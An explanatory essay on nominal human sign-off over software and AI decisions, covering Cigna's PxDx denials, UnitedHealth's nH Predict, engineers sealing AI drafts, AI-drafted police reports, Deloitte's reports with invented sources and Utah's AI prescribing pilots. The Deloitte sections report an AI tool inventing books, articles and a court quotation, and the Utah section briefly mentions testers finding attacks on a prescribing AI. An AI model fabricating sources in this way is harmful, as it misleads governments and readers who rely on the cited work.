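In autumn 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The letter was signed by a Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. Van Terheyden suspected she hadn't taken much care over it. ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum in 2023, found from internal Cigna records that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

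### How PxDx worked

The system behind the letter was called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It was rule-based software, not a language model, and Cigna had used it for more than a decade. A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, drew up a list of tests and treatments Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. The software compared each claim with the list. If the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

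The list made it profitable to deny small claims. Cigna normally had a nurse and a doctor check a claim before rejecting it. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test that detects nerve damage. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although the staff had acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

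According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No court has yet tested these figures, but the 1.2 seconds is easy to believe. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Working 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds per claim. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for roughly 30 doctors.

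Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna has described the article in court as "misleading and inflammatory". Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

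The documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals are a poor measure of this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and many people would rather pay a few hundred dollars than argue. It is also unclear how many claims PxDx approved.

### Why the software needed a doctor's signature

Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Software can reject a claim by itself when the problem is clerical. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, use a system that automatically stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not decide whether the treatment was necessary. At Cigna, when a claim did not match a list, a medical director's signature meant that rejecting it counted as a medical judgement.

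Regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use professional expertise. In van Terheyden's case, a reviewer could have learned that he had persistent bone pain, that his doctor suspected a deficiency, and that the test had confirmed it. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

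A doctor who opens the file may still make a poor decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

Muney argues that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would raise the cost of healthcare for everyone. He has a point, because if the list is medically sound, a doctor who reads 50 files about the same mismatch may reach the same answer 50 times. This supports having doctors approve the list and telling patients that software applied it, but it does not justify a letter in which a doctor appears to have judged the patient's case.

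### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and he held that this could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

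A judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. Cigna produced evidence that it had never used PxDx to review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three could not challenge its use. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment, but he allowed them to try again.

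By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that the case should proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is also under way in Connecticut.

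UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, based on what happened to similar patients. In November 2023 patients and families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these forecasts in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. They also allege that the tool has "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

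UnitedHealth denies this. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who the company says apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use nH Predict's forecasts to help decide when to review a patient's stay.

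Even on that account, the forecast could affect the result. If nH Predict expects a patient to leave on day 17, a coordinator may schedule a review for around then, and the medical director may have to decide sooner than he otherwise would whether to stop payment. He could read the whole file and decide honestly without knowing that software had influenced the timing. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, and the evidence in the case may show how often they depart from the forecast.

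In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its March *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. The company does not have to hand over the source code.

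The order cites a U.S. Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

The case was still at the evidence stage in September 2026. That month, the court let UnitedHealth amend its formal answer and gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert reports (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). A timetable set in May had the case ready for trial in December 2027, though that date may have changed.

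### Why the companies took the blame

No doctor who signed denials is a named defendant in either lawsuit. The California plaintiffs sued two Cigna companies. The Minnesota plaintiffs sued three UnitedHealth companies and 50 unidentified "Does". UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) says the Does do not exist.

The patients are suing the companies rather than the doctors who signed the denials, mainly because the companies made the promises about who would decide. A treating doctor, by contrast, can face a malpractice claim. For lawyers, Rule 11 attaches the duty to the signature instead. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case also want a court to stop the company from using PxDx in this way and to make it return money, and a medical director could do neither.

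Whom people blamed also depended on the evidence they had. Van Terheyden had only a letter, so he suspected the doctor who had signed it. The internal records showed that Cigna had designed the system, estimated its savings and sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A total of 300,000 denials in two months looks like company policy rather than one doctor's carelessness. If the records had stayed private, each patient might have gone on blaming the doctor who signed their denial.

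So far, these doctors are not a good example of a moral crumple zone, and some people may think they have got off lightly. Nobody can sign 121,000 denials in two months and believe that they have reviewed them. Unlike the radiologists who missed planted errors, the doctors did not need to detect a subtle mistake, because they knew they were not opening the files. They could have refused to sign. The scorecards suggest that someone would have noticed, but ProPublica does not report what happened to anyone who refused. The doctors have faced some consequences, since ProPublica published the names and denial totals of three of them.

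The doctors' signatures protected Cigna for a while. A former executive who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. If Drozd had accepted that pressing a button counts as deciding, Cigna could have kept the savings from PxDx while patients continued to blame its doctors.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

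The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed clinician "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny care as medically unnecessary. California already had this rule when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly listed it as existing law in its analysis of the bill, and Drozd relied on it in the Cigna case.

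SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, added rules for the software. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", according to Reed Smith (2024), so it probably covers a system like PxDx whatever Cigna calls it. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the law also appears to apply to reviews after treatment. This matters because PxDx dealt with bills for care that patients had already received. Insurers must periodically check the accuracy of their tools. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime, so this law also targets the company.

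SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and the treating provider's recommendation, so signing a batch of unopened files would break the law. But it sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials a doctor may sign. An earlier draft of the bill, California Legislature's *CA SB1120*, called for a licensed physician to supervise the use of AI tools, which a doctor could arguably have done without reading any files.

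A doctor who opened each file for 20 seconds would be harder to challenge. Drozd thought 1.2 seconds was too short for oversight, but he did not need to say how long would be enough. Insurers must also give patients reasons for a denial, but a letter can state a reason without recording what the doctor read. The stated reason can also be wrong, as it was in Van Terheyden's first letter.

Other states have passed similar laws. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas's SB 815, also from 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Neither law sets a minimum time for each review or limits the number of reviews. State laws may do little for people in Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans at issue in the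 UnitedHealth case, because federal law overrode most of the claims in that case. Federal guidance from 2024 lets those plans use AI to assist with coverage decisions as long as human professionals are involved in deciding what is medically necessary.

A minimum review time would be easy to evade, because a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else, and it would be unnecessary for simple claims. Requiring insurers to report how many denials each doctor signs would be more useful. Cigna already counted them every month, and a regulator who saw 121,000 under one doctor's name would not need review times to see the problem. Regulators could also have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, to estimate how many were wrong, which can't be determined from the leaked documents or the court orders.

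## Engineers, police officers and consultants: three rules for signing a report

An engineer who sealed drawings the way Cigna's medical directors signed denials would break licensing rules even if every drawing was correct. Police officers and consultants make weaker promises. A police officer in California who signs an AI-drafted report certifies that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true, but they need not have directed the writing. A consulting firm promises whatever its contract requires, and perhaps no individual has promised anything.

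| Signer | What the signature certifies | What could later show whether anyone checked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The engineer directed the work and is competent to judge it | Calculations and other records that the engineer keeps |
| Police officer in California | The officer reviewed the report and its facts are true | The AI's first draft, which the department must keep |
| Consulting firm | The report meets the terms of the contract | Whatever the firm chose to keep |

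### Engineers must control what they seal

American states license engineers, and an engineer's seal marks a drawing or report as the work of a licence holder. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion on AI drafting, applies a code of ethics that forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or any document "not prepared under their direction and control".

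State rules are similar. One published by the Wisconsin Legislature defines responsible charge as "direct, personal, active supervision and control" of the work. An older version, in a register from the Wisconsin Legislature (1975), excluded casual review of finished plans and the "mere assumption" of responsibility by a licensed person "without control of work". The second exclusion comes close to describing a moral crumple zone, more than 40 years before Elish's article. But Wisconsin treated the person who accepted such an arrangement as breaking the rules, not as a victim of it.

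Engineers call the classic violation "plan stamping." Suppose an unlicensed designer draws up plans for a house and pays an engineer $500 to seal them after a quick look. The engineer has made a false promise even if the house is sound. The rule therefore forbids nominal sign-off before it harms anyone, whereas a negligence claim would require actual damage, such as cracks in the house.

NSPE's opinion applies this rule to an experienced environmental engineer who has to deliver two documents for the same site, a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of infrastructure plans. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer drafts both documents with AI tools, including one new to the market. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned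 dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review decided that the engineer had kept control of the report but had failed to maintain responsible charge over the plans. The engineer had acted unethically, but no one was injured because nobody had built anything from the plans. The board also criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving technical citations out of the report.

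The decision about the report is more lenient than NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, which requires involvement from conception to completion and excludes people who only review finished documents. The engineer produced both documents in much the same way, by giving the client's information to an AI tool and adjusting the output, but checked one more carefully than the other.

Other opinions also suggest that a thorough check can be enough. In an earlier NSPE case, an engineer trusted the staff he had hired and sealed their plans without detailed review. The board called it unethical to seal plans that he had neither prepared nor "reviewed and checked in detail". The American Society of Civil Engineers went further and cleared an engineer who had sealed plans after checking all of the calculations (ASCE, 2005). However, ASCE's guidelines, unlike NSPE's code, expressly mentioned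 work that an engineer had reviewed.

This seems the right approach to AI drafts, because the public needs correct plans more than it needs the engineer to have drawn them. But early involvement helps with errors that a later review tends to miss. NSPE compares using AI to directing an intern, to whom an engineer would give guidelines and constraints before the work starts. An engineer who first lists the safety features that local regulations require can check the finished plans against the list, instead of having to notice unprompted that something is missing.

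North Carolina's rule makes the duty more practical. According to training slides from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026), an engineer in responsible charge must keep the calculations and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The engineer also has the burden of proving responsible charge. Two engineers can certify the same document if each notes under the seal which subject they are vouching for, and a similar rule could have helped the five lawyers in *Lexos*.

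### How often anyone enforces the rule

A seal looks the same whether the engineer spent a week on the plans or five minutes. In NSPE's scenario, the poor review came to light because the client found errors. If the AI had happened to produce correct plans, the review would have been just as poor, but probably nobody would have known.

NSPE's ethics opinions cannot show how common enforcement is, because they interpret the society's code for engineers who want guidance. NSPE had published nearly 650 cases by 2021, and plan stamping was one of that year's topics (*New Ethics Case Studies Published*, NSPE, 2021). State boards decide whether an engineer loses a licence, and they can usually act only on cases they hear about.

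AI may make plan stamping harder to detect, because an engineer who seals an AI draft may have no witness. In traditional plan stamping, the designer who drew the plans can complain or testify that the engineer never looked at them. North Carolina's burden of proof would help, because a board could pick sealed projects at random and ask for the calculations. An engineer who had none would be in trouble even if the building was sound.

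The rule also depends on having enough engineers who can honestly claim competence, and their number depends on what they must be competent in. NSPE's board judged the environmental engineer by knowledge of groundwater, and did not consider the engineer incompetent for never having used the AI drafting tool. But in an opinion from about 1990 on computer-aided drafting, the board wanted engineers to be proficient with the software and to understand its limitations.

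If competence means knowing how a particular AI model tends to fail, few engineers have it, especially when the model changes every few months. If it means being able to check the output some other way, many engineers do. A bridge engineer can recalculate the load on a beam without knowing why the software chose that beam. Engineers could lose this ability through lack of practice, or if AI designs become too complicated to check independently.

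The most honest engineers would then admit their limits and refuse to seal the work, and clients would take it to engineers with lower standards. Strict enforcement would prevent some of this, but clients would have to wait for the few engineers who qualify. One alternative is to let engineers certify something narrower, such as having run specified tests on the design, provided the public understands that the seal means only this.

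Firms can help by paying for independent calculations and training. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an ACEC Research Institute industry study that draws on interviews with engineering leaders, concludes that firms must manage "organizational capability—not just technology". That is good advice, but the licence belongs to the individual engineer, who may not control the firm's budget. The rule at least gives engineers a strong argument for refusing an employer who asks for a quick seal, because sealing would put their licence at risk, but it helps less if they would lose their job by refusing.

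### Police reports and the missing first draft

Unlike other signers, police officers usually witnessed what the report describes. Axon sells police departments body cameras and Draft One, a product that writes reports from the cameras' audio. EFF, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using Axon's manuals and police records.

Draft One gives the audio to a version of ChatGPT, which writes a narrative of the encounter. It does not use the video, so it leaves gaps in brackets where officers can add what they saw, though they can also delete the brackets. The officer then signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made any edits needed to match their own recollection. The original draft disappears after the officer pastes the text into the department's records system and closes the window.

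An officer who was at the scene is more likely than any outside reviewer to catch some errors. But memory is imperfect, and a fluent draft might influence what the officer remembers. As with radiologists, writing down a few key facts before opening the draft would probably help.

Suppose the final report states that a man admitted owning a bag of drugs. On the recording, he only said "yeah" while the officer was talking, to show he was listening. The recording can prove that the report is wrong, but it can't show whether the software or the officer introduced the mistake, because the final report would be the same either way. The software may have misread "yeah" as a confession and the officer may have missed the error, which would be a careless review. Or the software may have described the exchange correctly and the officer may have changed it, which could be a lie.

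A saved first draft would usually show quickly whether the officer or the software introduced the false statement. Without it, an honest officer may be suspected of lying because of a software error, and a dishonest one can blame the software. Either way, the man who never confessed could face charges. EFF worries more about dishonest officers, because departments can punish official dishonesty severely but may be more lenient if the AI seems responsible.

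Axon deleted the drafts deliberately. Its product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. A colleague argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and the officer. EFF is right about the first draft, because only that draft lets a reader tell the software's work from the officer's, but the case for saving every later edit is weaker.

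The audit logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. Axon also told one police department about a bug that, at least three times, had let officers bypass safeguards meant to discourage them from submitting drafts unread. In those cases, a signature in the log would have been poor evidence that the officer had reviewed the draft.

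### What California now requires

California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to CalMatters (2025). The statute, *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police agencies to have a policy that every AI-assisted report name the AI program and state that AI wrote some or all of it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". This is a stronger promise than Axon's acknowledgement, which only required the report to match the officer's recollection. NSPE's board, by contrast, decided that engineers have no general duty to tell clients about AI use, but encouraged them to do so.

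The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and record who used the AI and which footage went into the report. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so a defence lawyer should not be able to present the software's mistake as the officer's earlier account. This seems fair, since the officer had not yet agreed to anything in the draft.

An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, but the final law covers only the first. An officer might reject an accurate first draft, ask the software for another, and edit a second one that contains an error. Anyone who compared the first draft with the final report would think the officer had added the error.

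Before the bill passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply because it never saved the first draft. The law therefore put pressure on Axon as well as on officers. Departments still assign final responsibility to the person who signs. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which applies the new law, says staff are "responsible for the contents of any official report they generate".

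Saved drafts could also show how well officers review in general. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list theirs. A department that kept drafts could count how many its officers approved unchanged and compare a sample with the recordings. An officer may have read a draft and left it unchanged because it was right, so a wrong draft approved unchanged is better evidence that the officer didn't read it.

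California's statute does not require anyone to make these comparisons. It sets no minimum review time and no penalty for an officer who signs without reading, though other laws and department rules may apply. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept police narratives written with AI. That avoids nominal sign-off but gives up any time the software would have saved.

### Deloitte's report with invented sources

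Consultants do not need a licence to advise a government. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked about sources in the report that seemed not to exist.

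Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes the journalist's list of problems with the report. The report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford confirmed did not exist, one of them on five different pages. An article by Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. Another, by Terry Carney, was real but had the wrong title, and the journalist suggested that Deloitte had misused its argument. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The corrected version left out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

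Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. But shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" citations. The false references came from work that must have seemed clerical. People who expect to check a legal argument may not expect a formatting tool to change which book a footnote cites.

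The staff had received training in checking AI output against sources. In September, Deloitte wrote that the staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter of apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if the review was less thorough than the firm's rules required. Looking up each source in a library catalogue would have been enough to find the errors. The case therefore resembles those of the lawyers who cited invented cases, and is a poor example of people who had no chance to find the error.

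Deloitte also told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologised for the citations but "at no point" had told her department that AI was responsible. She demanded a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. A department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. The refund was about 22% of the contract, so Deloitte kept roughly A$342,000.

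Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. This is plausible for the findings that came from analysing the code, but less reassuring for the legal discussion. Any argument there that relied on the invented books lost that support when Deloitte removed the citations, and if no argument relied on them, it is unclear why the report cited them.

### A firm can pay without anyone having promised to check

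No licensed individual had sealed the Deloitte report, so the government dealt with the firm. This had an advantage over the way courts treat lawyers under Rule 11, because the department did not have to work out which employee had pasted a citation into ChatGPT. The organisation that set the deadlines and review procedures also paid the refund, although a junior consultant would have been easier to blame.

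The partner in charge of the report was leaving the firm after Deloitte had promised disciplinary measures, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. The partner presumably had the authority to insist on proper checks, so the term "moral crumple zone" probably doesn't fit. But Deloitte did not name the partner, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the blame was fair.

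The disadvantage of relying on the firm is that perhaps nobody had a personal reason to refuse to release the report. Justice Marshall argued that penalising firms could improve supervision. That argument looks weaker here, because Deloitte had training, written policies, and money and a reputation at stake, and still delivered a report with invented sources. A large firm may see an occasional refund as a cost of doing business.

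Fortune (2025) reported suspected AI errors in another Deloitte report, a 526-page study of healthcare that had cost the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million. The province released it in May 2025, months before the Australian refund, so the case is not evidence about whether refunds deter carelessness.

Western Australia later paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still cited sources that did not exist. Its appendix also gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they added up to A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI caused that mistake, but anyone could have found it by checking the sum. Readers can take more care when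 they know AI was used, but disclosure doesn't ensure that someone at the firm has checked the work carefully.

The state first ordered Deloitte to correct the study, after what Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) called "internet sleuths" found errors. It then asked for its money back, and by late November it had suspended Deloitte from state government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). A suspension could cost Deloitte far more than A$166,000 in lost contracts, so it is more likely than a refund to change how the firm checks its work.

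Governments could also borrow from the engineers' rule and require a named consultant to certify that they have checked every source. That person would have a reason to delay a report that was not ready. But the firm could also blame them for mistakes, even if it had allowed only one afternoon to check several hundred footnotes. The contract should therefore also require the firm to record how much time the consultant had, and to refund the client regardless of who was at fault.

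## Utah's trial of AI prescribing with less and less physician approval

Utah is testing whether an AI can issue two kinds of prescription without a physician's approval. Physicians approve every prescription at first, but if the trials go well, most will eventually go to a pharmacy without a physician reading them first.

The trials are possible because Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can relax existing rules for a particular AI product for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

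### Renewals and first prescriptions

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks for a more recent prescription in an outside database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If everything seems in order, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

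Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI writes first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photos of their face, and the AI uses the photos to recommend a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and the company's clinicians handle anything else.

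Both pilots withdraw physician approval in three stages. Nolla's are described by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| What physicians do | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
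| Check a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

In April 2026, a physician was still approving every renewal in Doctronic's pilot. When the pilot became public, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but that describes the pilot's last stage.

### What each stage can detect

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Nolla's physicians have only 100 patients to review, so they should have time to check each case carefully. But they see what the AI collected, so a poor photo or a question the AI never asked could mislead them too. They may also defer to the AI's recommendation, as many of the radiologists did in the experiments with planted errors.

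The first stage is also too short to reveal uncommon errors. If 1% of Nolla's prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no errors.

In the second stage, the physician can still find a mistake and contact the patient, but the patient may already be using the drug. Catching the mistake a day or two late matters little for most acne creams but would matter more for a blood thinner. By the 500th patient, an error that affects 1 in 100 prescriptions will almost certainly have occurred at least once, but one that affects 1 in 1,000 probably won't have.

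Checking a sample of prescriptions can reveal a common problem with the AI, but it doesn't protect patients whose prescriptions aren't in the sample. Suppose Nolla's physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. Each week's sample would have about an 18% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), and it would take 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 150 wrong ones would have gone out by then.

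This assumes that the physician recognises every error in the sample. If physicians missed two thirds of them, as doctors did when reviewing AI-drafted messages in Biro's experiment, the weekly chance of finding an error would fall from 18% to about 6.5%. They may well do better, since someone with 20 prescriptions to check can spend longer on each than someone with 1,000.

Doctronic's sample is a percentage, so it grows with the business, but it covers the range of drugs poorly. The company's list has about 190 drugs, so the first 250 patients average 1.3 per drug, and many drugs may not come up at all before the second stage. Dinsmore describes a stricter rule, in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each *class* of drug. That would be a much better test, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients.

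### Who answers for a bad prescription

At least on paper, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. Anyone harmed by the AI keeps their usual legal remedies, and Doctronic must protect the state agencies from claims arising from its work.

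Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. Doctronic's agreement has no such clause.

Neither company has agreed to pay for every mistake. A patient may still have to prove carelessness or a defective product, and one who wins will collect little if the company has no money. Doctronic must have the "financial resources" to use its AI responsibly, but its agreement doesn't require insurance, though it may have bought some anyway. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah's law allows these agreements to include restitution to users, but Doctronic's doesn't provide for any.

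The main rule Utah has relaxed for Doctronic is the ban on practising without a licence. The licensing division promises not to enforce it against the AI's prescription renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The state also exempted the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient trying to prove a mistake might need those records, although Doctronic has promised to log every decision the AI makes.

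A physician's name can still appear on a renewal. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline a provider who works for Doctronic and relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or other providers. In the later stages, this could cover a doctor named on thousands of renewals they have never read.

This is nominal sign-off with the state's permission. The state's promise removes the threat to the doctor's licence, but it covers only enforcement by the licensing division, so a patient could still sue the doctor. A court might decide that a doctor who never dealt with the patient owed them no duty, or that lending a name was enough to create one. In the second case, the doctor could become a moral crumple zone, though one who had agreed to the arrangement. Putting the company's name on the prescription would be simpler.

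Pharmacists are in a more awkward position. Doctronic's proposal calls them "an additional layer of clinical oversight", because they can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a physician, but it also describes them as overburdened. The promise not to discipline providers covers only those who work for Doctronic, which leaves out most pharmacists. Once physicians stop approving renewals, a pharmacist may be the last licensed person who could stop a bad one.

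### The first results

In Doctronic's published results for the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI sent the other 28% to a physician to decide, as TechTarget also reports. The sample was small and the data came from the company's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

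This is lower than the figure given at the launch, when a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026)). That figure may come from a company study of 500 urgent care consultations, which involved different decisions from renewals and in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time.

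The AI may have been right in some of these disagreements, because physicians can be too cautious and sometimes disagree with each other. The 9% rate also suggests that the physicians were actually reading the cases, which is reassuring. But if the rate stayed the same in the final stage, physicians would object to about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the AI approved if they reviewed them all. A 10% sample would include about nine of those, and the other 81 would go ahead.

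About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the most serious disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk", based on Doctronic's analysis. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways to attack the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence that patients benefited.

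### Why removing the signature might help

A company held responsible for its product has a reason to improve it, and can do so more easily than a doctor who approves its output. If the AI keeps overlooking a drug interaction, Doctronic can fix the software for everyone, while a doctor has to correct each prescription. The company also sees the complaints and disagreements from all its patients. It has less reason to fix mistakes that patients don't notice or that are too small to sue over, which probably include most mistakes with acne cream.

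Ending routine approval is also more honest than keeping an approval that means nothing, like the signatures on Cigna's denial letters. Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with an AI, and patients can ask for a human physician at any point. Utah is keeping some review even in the final stage, although there is a theoretical argument for dropping supervision altogether once an AI is accurate enough.

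The strongest practical argument for the trial is that doctors are scarce. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Doctors also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If the alternative is a patient running out of blood pressure tablets, an occasional mistake by the AI may be the smaller risk. The results so far do not show how often patients would otherwise run out of medication.

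### What the medical bodies object to

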